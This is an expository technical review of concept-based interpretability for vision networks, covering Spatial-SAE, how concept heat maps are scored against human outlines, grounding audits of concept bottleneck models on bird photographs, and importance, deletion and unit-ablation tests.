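In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues proposed Spatial-SAE, which takes the neighbours into account. It splits each patch's code into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ is for content that a patch shares with its neighbours, such as a stretch of hedge. The other part, $r_i$, which they call the innovation, is for local details such as edges and small objects. The training objective for one image is

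$$\tfrac12\lVert H-(S+R)D\rVert_F^2+\lambda_S\lVert S\rVert_1+\lambda_R\lVert R\rVert_1+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}w_{ij}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert R\rVert_F^2-\sum_{i\sim j}w_{ij}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big].$$

The matrices $S$ and $R$ contain the two parts of the codes for all patches. The first three terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalties. The sums in the brackets run over pairs of neighbouring patches with weights $w_{ij}$. The first sum penalises differences between neighbouring smooth codes, and the last rewards differences between neighbouring innovations. The term with $\kappa$ stops this reward from growing without limit, and $\mu$ sets the strength of all three.

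For the hedge, with weights of 1, the first sum is 0 if one smooth atom is used throughout and 6 if two atoms alternate, because each of the two switches on or off three times along the row. The continuous solution now has the lower total.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial activations with known concepts, comparing it with four kinds of SAE. It recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 comparisons, including every one with TopK and BatchTopK, nearly every one with JumpReLU, and about 86 percent of those with ReLU. It always reconstructed the activations more accurately than JumpReLU but less accurately than the other three. The researchers did not draw the data from the exact model behind their method, but the data still combined smooth regions with small local spots, which is the structure that Spatial-SAE assumes.

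Part of the gain could have come from having two codes alone, so the researchers compared Spatial-SAE with the same two-part network without the spatial terms ($\mu = 0$). The spatial terms improved the detection of active concepts in all settings, by up to 6.9 percentage points when $\mu$ was well chosen.

On DINOv2, Spatial-SAE improved every measure of interpretability for all four kinds. One measure was the detection score of the best atom for each labelled class, divided by that of a linear probe. For TopK, this ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent. A measure of whether patches in the same labelled region have similar codes rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model that wasn't told which method had produced each map also rated the new maps higher.

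The drawback was again less accurate reconstruction, especially of fine detail. Ordinary SAEs explained 0.11 more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 more in patterns that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly lie in the slow patterns. That is plausible for hedges and ceilings but less so for the narrow outlines that DINOv2's boundary atoms follow.

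A more continuous map may also be a less reliable guide to what caused the activation. Spatial-SAE computes a patch's smooth code from its neighbours alone, without the patch's own activation vector. A patch in the middle of a hedge could therefore get the smooth code for "hedge" even if it shows a letterbox. The innovation is meant to correct this, but smoothness still isn't evidence of accuracy, because some gaps in a map correctly show where a concept is absent.

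### How much location survives in a transformer

Several results suggest that positions in a transformer remain meaningful despite all this mixing. In transformers with a class token, each final patch token still corresponds mostly to its own patch, although Raghu and colleagues found that tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other parts of the edge. Skip connections help explain why position is preserved, because in the second half of the network they carry most of each patch token's content forward.

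Results from probes trained on single patch tokens are consistent with this. In transformers with a class token, these probes identified the class of the whole image poorly, probably because each patch token still contained mostly local information. In a transformer trained with average pooling, one token from the highest layer was about as useful for classification as all the tokens together.

Patch tokens can also outline objects. Fel and colleagues took the three main directions of variation among the tokens of a photograph and displayed them as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures followed the shapes of objects, although nobody had trained DINOv2 to outline them. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) instead fitted a separate direction for each photograph so that its activation map matched an object that people had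 marked. Across six convolutional and transformer networks, the maps were competitive with those of established methods.

This shows that the activations contain enough information to recover an object's outline. But Mikriukov and colleagues fitted each direction to the marked object, so their result doesn't show that one general direction would find the object in a new photograph. A good outline also doesn't show what the activation depends on. For example, the map of an "Elsewhere" concept could outline a rabbit very well if light and dark were reversed.

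*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result. In its method, a language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears", and CLIP estimates how well each phrase fits each position in the photographs. A variation on non-negative matrix factorisation then uses these estimates as fixed codes and finds the atoms that best rebuild the classifier's activations. For a new photograph, the method computes the codes from the activations.

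In convolutional networks, the maps usually picked out the right parts, such as the neck of an electric guitar, but in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, they were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline. "Cold blooded", a phrase for crocodiles, was active on the surrounding rock and water, and "hunting stance" across an entire photograph of a bear. Some concepts defined by colour or texture were located more accurately, such as "yellow peel" for bananas.

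Akash and colleagues also removed the most important concepts from the activations and measured how much the predictions worsened. On this deletion score, a ResNet-34 reached 0.90 and the transformer only 0.02. But the transformer's low score has an explanation unrelated to location. The researchers changed the patch tokens shortly before the end of the network, but not the class token. By then, the class token had collected information from the patches in all earlier layers, and the network computes the class scores from that token alone. Removing a perfectly located "ears" concept at that stage might have changed the predictions just as little.

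The score shows only that the classifier hardly needed these concepts in the patch tokens for its final step. The concepts may still have mattered earlier, and their maps may be in the right place. Akash and colleagues also warn against comparing the score with those for convolutional networks. The unchanged class token may also explain why the transformer scored 0.98 on the opposite test, in which they put concepts back and measured how well the prediction recovered.

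The maps are better evidence of poor localisation, although they are examples from only four classes and a phrase like "cold blooded" has no obvious location in a photograph. But an elephant's ears do have a location, and the same method had located parts well in convolutional networks. Akash and colleagues conclude that this kind of factorisation doesn't transfer directly to transformers.

The results for DINOv2 suggest a narrower conclusion, because differences in training may explain some of the difference in the maps. DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the content of masked patches, which gives each patch token a local task. A classifier that computes its scores from the class token gives its patch tokens no such task. Akash and colleagues call for a deletion test that takes the class token into account. One option is to remove a concept from the patch tokens in an early layer, before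 the class token has collected much of it, and run the rest of the network again.

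## Checking a claimed location against the image

To check whether a heat map for "wheel" is in the right place, researchers usually compare it with a region that people have marked as a wheel. Different ways of scoring this comparison can rank the same maps in different orders. A low score may be due to a fault in either the map or the network.

### Scoring a heat map

A common score is again intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A heat map has no sharp edges, so researchers first choose a threshold and keep only the positions with values above it.

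Suppose a vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and an object fills 20 of them. A map that marks 40 patches, including all 20 of the object's, has an IoU of 20/40 = 0.5. A map that marks 20 patches, 15 of them on the object, has an IoU of 15/25 = 0.6. The smaller map gets the higher score even though it misses a quarter of the object.

Another score, the energy-based pointing game, needs no threshold. It measures the share of the heat that falls inside the marked region:

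$$\frac{\sum_i A_i M_i}{\sum_i A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the heat at position $i$ and $M_i$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If every marked patch is equally hot, the scores for some possible maps are:

| Map | IoU | Share of heat on the object | Share of the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patches, 20 on the object | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 patches, 15 on the object | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
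| 1 patch, on the object | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All 196 patches | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A heat map with a single hot patch on the object has all its heat there, which is a perfect share. A uniform map locates nothing, but its share equals the fraction of the image the object fills. The average share over many photographs therefore depends partly on how large the objects are.

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, correct for size with a score called normalised region accuracy. They mark the hottest 1 percent of the image, then the hottest 2 percent and so on, compute the IoU each time and take the area under the resulting curve. They then compare this area with the areas for a random map and a perfect one:

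$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Without the correction, a random map of a large object would score higher than a perfect map of a small one. For an object that fills half the image, the uncorrected area is about 0.60 for a perfect map and 0.31 for a random one. For an object that fills 5 percent, the figures are about 0.17 and 0.04.

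Outlining every beak and tail takes a lot of work, so some datasets mark only a point for each part. Researchers can check whether the map's hottest position lies close to that point. This test uses only the hottest position, so a map that covers the whole bird passes for "beak" if it is slightly hotter at the beak than elsewhere.

### Recent results

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, tested how well maps from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's patch tokens locate objects. They used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined 150 categories such as sky and lake. They marked the area where a map exceeded a threshold, and at each threshold computed precision (the share of the marked area that lies on the object) and recall (the share of the object that is marked). The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.399, where 1 is perfect. Attention maps from two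 vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, scored 0.302 and 0.098.

The comparison gives the SAE an advantage, because Choi and Lim used outlines in the training images to match its atoms with categories, while the attention maps needed only the category's name. Attention weights also show where a model draws information from, which may not be where a concept is active. The SAE's maps were less accurate for small objects because their grid had only 16 by 16 positions.

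Kuroki and Yamasaki's results show that the choice of score can change which method ranks best. Their method, CE-FAM, combines all the channels of a layer into a map for each concept. They compared it with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which match concepts with single channels. For a ResNet-18 on photographs with outlined objects, CE-FAM had the worst normalised region accuracy, 0.492 against 0.563 and 0.527. But its hit rate, the share of cases in which this accuracy exceeds 0.5, was by far the best, at 53 percent against 26 and 14 percent.

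The scores conflict because the two older methods find no channel for some concepts. Kuroki and Yamasaki leave these cases out of the average accuracy but count them as failures in the hit rate. A method can therefore get a higher average by producing maps only for the concepts it locates well.

Parts are harder to locate than whole objects. On the Broden images, with a ResNet-50, CE-FAM's hit rate was 44 percent for objects and 19 percent for parts. These figures are inflated because the researchers used the human outlines to pick the best of four candidate maps. When they used only the method's top-ranked map, the average hit rate across all concept types fell from 25 to 15 percent.

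The accuracy of a claimed location also depends heavily on the network being explained. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected three image networks to the same language model and interpreted the image tokens with an SAE trained on text. When one of the most active concepts named an object in the photograph, they checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 93 percent of cases for DINOv2, 70 percent for I-JEPA and 20 percent for CLIP. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which matches whole images with captions and does little to keep each patch's content separate.

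This doesn't necessarily contradict the better result for CLIP in *ConceptScope*. Choi and Lim selected atoms whose maps fit labelled objects, whereas Kravets and colleagues took the most active concepts, regardless of where they were in the image.

### Concept bottleneck models

The question of location has practical consequences for concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A CBM predicts a class in two steps:

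$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat{c} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{y}.$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of scores $\hat{c}$ for named concepts, such as "curved beak" and "red wing". The label predictor $f$, often a weighted sum, turns these scores into a class prediction $\hat{y}$. People can read the scores as an explanation. They can also correct them, for example by setting "curved beak" to 0 when the beak is straight, and let the model predict the class again.

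Both uses require the scores to be grounded, which means that the score for "curved beak" has to depend on the beak. If it depends on the bird's plumage instead, the label predictor learns during training to use the score as a measure of plumage. When a person later corrects the score after looking at the beak, the label predictor still uses it as a measure of plumage.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) gets its concept scores by projecting an existing network's activations onto concept activation vectors. A label-free CBM uses a language model to list the concepts and a network such as CLIP to detect them, so people don't have to label the images. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes both a vector and a score for each concept and predicts the class from the vectors, which can contain more information than the scores.

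Most tests of grounding use CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One person per photograph recorded which of 312 attributes were present, and the dataset includes the positions of up to 15 body parts. Koh and colleagues reduced the attributes to 112 concepts and gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote.

### Whether concept scores depend on the right region

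Aysel and colleagues tested a post-hoc CBM on these birds. They matched 89 of the concepts with 12 body parts and made a concept activation map for each concept. For the concept that contributed most to the prediction, the centre of the correct body part lay in the hottest twelfth of the map only 13.3 percent of the time, and in the hottest half 59 percent of the time.

These results are barely better than chance. A randomly placed point would fall inside a region covering a twelfth of the image 8.3 percent of the time, and inside one covering half the image 50 percent. The labels also included the most important concept in only about 55 percent of the photographs whose species the model classified correctly.

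Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested concept scores without using heat maps. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict it. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score alone. They measured this in three ways:

- The leakage test searches for the change outside the region that alters the score most.
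- The intervention test compares images in which the concept has the same true value but other concepts differ, and records the largest difference in its score.
- The masking test covers the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the changes in the score.

For $k$ concepts, the leakage for an image $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\max_{x'}\,\lvert g_j(x') - g_j(x)\rvert,$$

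where $g_j$ is the score for concept $j$ and $x'$ may differ from $x$ only outside that concept's region.

Raman and colleagues first used artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several places. The shape at one place gave no information about the others, so a network had nothing to gain from combining them. Seven-layer networks identified every shape correctly but still had leakages above 0.9. A carefully chosen change elsewhere in the image could almost reverse a score. Deeper networks had more leakage than shallow ones, even when their receptive fields were the same size.

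Leakage measures a worst case, however, and may not reflect what happens on ordinary images. In the masking test, covering the right shape changed a seven-layer CBM's scores by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed them by only 0.052. A CEM had less leakage (0.724 instead of 1.000), but its masking results were 0.380 and 0.355, so covering the wrong shape affected its scores almost as much as covering the right one. Masking is the more relevant test for finding which region a score normally depends on.

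On the bird photographs, the CBM failed the masking test too. Covering the relevant body part changed its scores by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one example, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same after the researchers covered the tail. The difference was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", at 0.144 against 0.095.

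A likely reason is that the features of a bird species occur together, so a network can infer the tail from the head. Raman and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose $s$ other concepts each take some telltale value in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and that this value determines the concept of interest with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Then a predictor that uses only those other concepts can have an error of at most

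$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

For example, if five independent concepts each have a telltale value that occurs in half the images and is 98 percent reliable, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The predictor would score very well on an accuracy test without ever using the concept's own region.

### An audit on bird photographs

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how bottleneck models reach their high accuracy on this dataset. It first compares the concept labels that Koh and colleagues assigned to whole species by majority vote with the labels for individual photographs. The two agree in only about 82 percent of cases, and in only 84 percent when the comparison is restricted to labels the annotators were sure of. Some disagreements arise because a bird's legs or tail are hidden, and others because the majority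 vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

A model that predicted only what is visible in each photograph would therefore match the species labels about 82 percent of the time. The CBM and the CEM matched them about 95 percent of the time, which they could do only by recognising something about the species and predicting its typical features, visible or not. A model that always recognised the species could get every concept label right without examining the individual features.

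Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts can identify a species by training classifiers on the concept labels for individual photographs, without the photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the CBM and 77 percent for the CEM. The researchers don't treat 37.5 percent as a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a network can detect shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

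Part of the CEM's accuracy does not come from its concept scores. A linear classifier reached 70 percent accuracy when given only these scores and 75 percent when given the internal vectors. The gap was wider when the researchers trained the CEM on the labels for individual photographs. The classifier then reached 52 percent with the scores and 69 percent with the vectors.

The concept scores themselves also contain more information about the species than the human labels do. To find where it comes from, the researchers varied the receptive field. They replaced a ResNet-50 with BagNets, convolutional networks in which each position in the last feature map depends on only a small square of the image. They trained all these networks to predict concepts but not species, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores:

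| Network | Receptive field | Accuracy on concepts | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel squares, species accuracy fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to the accuracy the human labels support. This suggests most of the extra information in the ResNet's scores came from outside the small area around a feature. Some of that information may have been legitimate, since a small square can't contain a whole wing pattern. Saralajew and colleagues caution that replacing the network may change more than its receptive field.

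Training BagNet-33 on the species as well as the concepts had the opposite effect. Its concept scores then predicted the species more accurately (55 percent, up from 43) but were less accurate about the features they were named after (71 percent, down from 90).

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

BagNet-33 matched the species labels for 90 percent of concepts, still well above 82 percent, so cues to the species must have influenced its scores too. Each of its concept scores is the highest value at any position, and that value depends on a single square of 33 by 33 pixels, so the researchers could find the exact square behind each score. They counted a concept as correctly located if the square's centre was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that the annotator had seen and the network had predicted.

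| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species labels, the network predicted many body, wing and tail concepts from the head. A bird's head is a strong clue to its species, and the species determines all the other labels. Training on labels for individual photographs weakened this shortcut, because the head no longer predicted the other labels perfectly. Tails and legs remained hard to locate, perhaps partly because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

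In the occlusion test, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred a random area or an unrelated body part. BagNet-33's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average when they blurred the described part. This was 0.355 more than for a random area but only 0.153 more than for an unrelated part. Blurring an unrelated part therefore lowered the scores by about 0.28, so the network was using evidence from parts that the concepts don't describe.

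The average also doesn't show how widely the drop in scores varied between concepts. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

Blurring the correct part lowered the CEM's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.034. That was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did, and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases. In those cases, someone inspecting the concept scores would see almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

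The audit covers one dataset, in which the concepts are unusually closely tied to the classes. The researchers tested whether the scores depend on the evidence that a person would inspect before correcting them, but they didn't test what happens when people make those corrections.

### Attempts to enforce locality

The structure of BagNets enforces locality, because a small receptive field limits how much of the image a score can depend on at once. But the head results show that this doesn't determine which small area the network uses.

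Another approach is to train a network to use the right area. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this without human concept labels. The method cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to estimate which concepts, such as "black beak", fit each patch. The model uses these estimates to learn a typical vector, or prototype, for each concept. An extra training penalty pushes the gradient-based map for a concept's score towards the positions that most resemble that concept's prototype.

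On the bird photographs, for 72 percent of concepts the marked area contained the point for the right body part, compared with 65 and 54 percent for two other label-free models. It also covered 51 percent of the box people had drawn around the part, compared with 38 percent for the better of the two. But the IoU rose only from 28.3 to 29.7 percent, so the new model's marked areas must have been considerably larger, which makes them more likely to contain a given point.

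These scores also favour the new model because its training directly adjusted the kind of map they measure. A deletion test is more independent. When the researchers blacked out the box around a concept, the new model's score for that concept kept 79 percent of its value on average, compared with 87 and 90 percent for the other models. For photographs of skin diseases, the figures were 66, 81 and 89 percent. The training made the scores depend more on the right region, but they still kept most of their value when that region was hidden.

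In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) build the bottleneck from maps instead of single scores. They draw a red circle at each of 49 places in a training image and use CLIP to estimate how well every concept fits the circled place. The bottleneck then learns to reproduce these estimates from the network's feature map. Its maps had an IoU of 58.3 percent with the outlines of objects, compared with 53.3 percent for Grad-CAM. However, the concepts in this test were the names of the classes, so the test doesn't show whether a map for "beak" would be on the beak.

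Changing the training data may help more than adding penalties. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, neither a penalty on large weights nor training on adversarial images brought leakage below about 0.6 without harming accuracy. But when the training images combined concepts in more ways, scores varied less between images in which the concept had the same true value. This variety makes it harder to predict one concept from another, so a network is more likely to learn to use the concept's own region.

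### Two explanations for a low score

Suppose a map for "wheel" highlights the road under a truck but no part of the wheel. The map may be wrong, and the network may actually use the wheel. This can happen because a concept can be active in one part of the image but depend on another. Or the map may be right, and the network may recognise wheels by the shadow on the road. Comparing the map with a human outline can't distinguish these cases, because the outline only shows where the wheel is and the overlap is zero in both.

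Covering parts of the image can distinguish them. If the concept's activation is 10 for the original photograph, the results might be:

| Area covered | Activation if the map is wrong | Activation if the map is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Wheel | 2 | 9 |
| Road under the truck | 9 | 2 |
| Random area of the same size | 9 | 9 |

The last row is a control, since covering any area can lower the activation slightly. If covering the wheel and covering the road both lower it sharply, the network uses both. If neither does, the photograph may contain enough other evidence, such as a second wheel, to keep the activation high.

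The two explanations require different fixes. If the map is wrong, researchers need a better way to locate the concept, such as tracing its activation back to the pixels. If the map is right, a better map would only show the same problem, and they need different training data or a different network.

Aysel and colleagues' figure of 13.3 percent is consistent with both explanations. Their maps come from the last feature map of a ResNet-18, where positions only roughly indicate where the evidence is, and the location score doesn't involve masking. Raman and colleagues' results for birds suggest that the network is responsible, because they don't rely on a heat map that could be wrong. The results for BagNet-33 suggest the same, because its highest value for a concept can't depend on anything outside the square that the researchers identified.

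A small change after masking can be misleading if the concept score is a probability, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If masking halves the log odds of "wheel" from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. This could explain some of the very small changes in the CEM's scores. Recording the log odds too would show whether it does.

High overlap with human outlines has a similar weakness. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano et al., 2026) explains a classifier without access to its activations. A language model that accepts images proposes concepts for a photograph, and a separate program, SAM 3, outlines them. These outlines may match human ones very well, but the match measures the accuracy of SAM 3, which would outline a wheel the same way even if the classifier ignored wheels.

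To test the classifier, Russo and colleagues remove each outlined concept, fill the gap with a plausible background and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. Removing a wheel, for example, shows whether the class prediction depends on it. To test whether an internal "wheel" pattern also depends on the wheel, researchers would have to record that pattern's activation before and after the same edit.

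## Whether the network uses a concept, and whether people can understand it

Discovery methods choose concepts that rebuild a layer's activations well, but those concepts may not affect the network's output. In their 2023 comparison of these methods, Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photograph, where a "grass" concept may help to describe the activations even if the network would recognise the dog just as well without it.

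Features often seem to be active without being used. *VisionLogic* ranks the features in a network's last layer by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them up one at a time until they reproduce the prediction. For one class in a vision transformer, one feature was active in 78 percent of the photographs but needed in only 10 percent. For a feature in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the figures were 93 and 9 percent. The procedure stops as soon as the right class is ahead, so the features it leaves out may still raise that class's score.

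### Scoring a concept's importance

Suppose a photograph's activation vector is approximately $zD$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the concepts and $D$ is the dictionary. If $g$ is the rest of the network, the class score is approximately $g(zD)$. The concepts are now inputs to $g$, so any method that scores the importance of pixels can also score the importance of concepts. Fel and colleagues showed that earlier importance measures were of this kind, and derived seven more. Three common measures are:

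- **Gradient:** how fast the score changes with the concept's strength, $\partial g/\partial z_i$. TCAV uses the sign of this number.
- **Occlusion:** how far the score falls when $z_i$ is set to zero and the other strengths stay the same.
- **Sobol index:** how much of the variation in the score depends on the concept when all the strengths vary at random.

For the Sobol index, researchers multiply each strength by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and repeat this many times. The index is

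$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid m_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where $m_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance that remains when those are fixed and only concept $i$ varies.

The calculation is simplest just before the output, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If $w_c$ contains the weights for class $c$ and $D_i$ is the concept's direction, then

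$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i z_i\,(D_i \cdot w_c).$$

The product $D_i \cdot w_c$ is the concept's alignment with the class. Setting $z_i$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $z_i\,(D_i \cdot w_c)$, regardless of the other concepts' strengths. Multiplying the gradient by the concept's strength gives the same number, and so do integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. RISE, which averages the score over many random masks, gives different numbers but ranks the concepts in the same order. Fel and colleagues prove that all four methods are optimal here by three standard tests. Because the effects add up, removing the concepts with the largest contributions first lowers the score fastest.

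To score a concept over many images, researchers replace $z_i$ with its average. Fel and colleagues ranked DINOv2's atoms this way, which favours atoms that are active across much of an image. For example, a background atom with an average strength of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.6 gets the same score as an "ear" atom with an average strength of 0.1 and an alignment of 3.

Scores for single images show details that are lost in an average. In photographs that a ResNet-50 classified as lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept 90 percent of the time. When the most important concept was "pile of round, yellow objects", the network was right only 40 percent of the time. The scores also suggested that the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

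### Why the measures disagree in earlier layers

In earlier layers, the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum, so the proof doesn't apply. Suppose "tyre" has a strength of 3 and "hubcap" a strength of 2. The table compares a score that adds the two with a score that takes only the larger one:

| Measure | Sum: tyre | Sum: hubcap | Larger: tyre | Larger: hubcap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
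| Gradient times strength | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sobol index | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

When the score is the sum of the tyre and hubcap strengths, three of the measures agree exactly. When the score is the larger of the two, gradient times strength assigns 3 to the tyre, but removing the tyre lowers the score by only 1, because the score then equals the hubcap's strength. Most of the measures give the hubcap no importance, but the Sobol index gives it some, because the random multipliers sometimes make the tyre weaker than the hubcap. The Sobol index has no sign, however, so a concept that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it.

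Fel and colleagues tested eight importance measures at several depths of a ResNet-50. The scores generally predicted the effects of removing concepts better towards the end of the network. This is a reason to prefer late layers for measuring importance, though not for finding where a concept first appears. Even in the last layer, the proof covers only the activations rebuilt from the dictionary, so whatever the dictionary leaves out can still affect the real score.

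Researchers can also look for sets of concepts instead of scoring each concept separately. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds: a smallest set of concepts that guarantees the prediction if left unchanged, and a smallest set that can alter the prediction if changed. If the network predicts "truck" whenever the larger of the tyre and hubcap values is at least 2, then either concept alone guarantees the prediction, but both have to change to alter it. Together, these sets describe the situation better than any row of the table.

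Checking such sets can require trying every combination of concepts, and a vocabulary of 30 concepts has about a billion combinations. The paper reduces each check to one run of the network by assuming that adding a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. This assumption is doubtful for networks that use a concept's absence as evidence. For example, adding a wheel to a photograph of a boat could well change the prediction.

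### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers check importance scores with deletion and insertion tests. In a concept deletion test, they set the strength of the most important concept to zero, then the next, and record the class score each time. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. An insertion test starts with all strengths at zero and adds the most important concepts first, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers summarize each test by the area under the curve of class score against the number of concepts deleted or added.

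Akash and colleagues used both tests to compare their language-based method, LAD, with three others on 500 ImageNet classes. They scaled the results so that higher is better:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The top concepts from ICE were almost enough to restore the prediction, but removing them did much less damage than removing the top concepts from the other methods. This could happen if ICE's remaining concepts contain much of the same evidence, as with the hubcap. FACE did best at deletion, but this may be partly because it is trained to make the rebuilt activations give the same predictions as the originals, which is close to what the test measures.

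Both tests can also produce activations that no photograph would. Principal component analysis, for example, can rebuild an activation with negative entries in a layer where the network replaces all negative values with zero. The later layers have never received such input, so the score may fall because the activation is unusual rather than because the concept is missing.

The effect of replacing a component's activation also depends on the replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. The network loses the information in the original activation, and the new value may also give later layers false information, which the paper calls spoofing. If a unit is active for wheels, setting it to zero in a photograph of a truck removes the information that there is a wheel and gives later layers the same signal as a photograph without one. The paper's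 solution is to use the constant that does the least damage on average. This reduces spoofing but can't always remove it, since every possible value may convey some information to later layers.

Replacing an activation with its average can be worse than replacing it with zero, even though the average might seem more neutral. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This is possibly because zero is a common activation in such networks, while the average may hardly ever occur. Another option is to copy the activation from a different image. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, considers this kind of replacement probably the most principled, because the copied activation has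 at least occurred naturally.

Finally, deleting a concept may have little effect on the output even if the network normally uses it. The concept can still influence the output by a route that the test leaves open, such as the class token in the vision transformer that Akash and colleagues tested. *The Hydra Effect* also describes self-repair, in which later parts of a language model compensate for a part that researchers have removed.

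### Removing units from trained networks

Much of the evidence that networks use particular concepts comes from removing single units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that units highly selective for one class were no more important for overall accuracy than other units. This early result raised the possibility that the units people find easiest to interpret contribute little.

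Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so even severe damage to a few classes barely changes it.

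Removing other units gave similar results. Without a unit that responds to waterfalls, accuracy on the class "waterfall" fell by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the typical effect, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest losses. Each class had 200 test photographs, so the loss for youth hostels was about 46 photographs. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

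In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 that recognises the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on the training images. They then tested how well the network could tell that class from all the others on new images, using a balanced test in which guessing scores 50 percent. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

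| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

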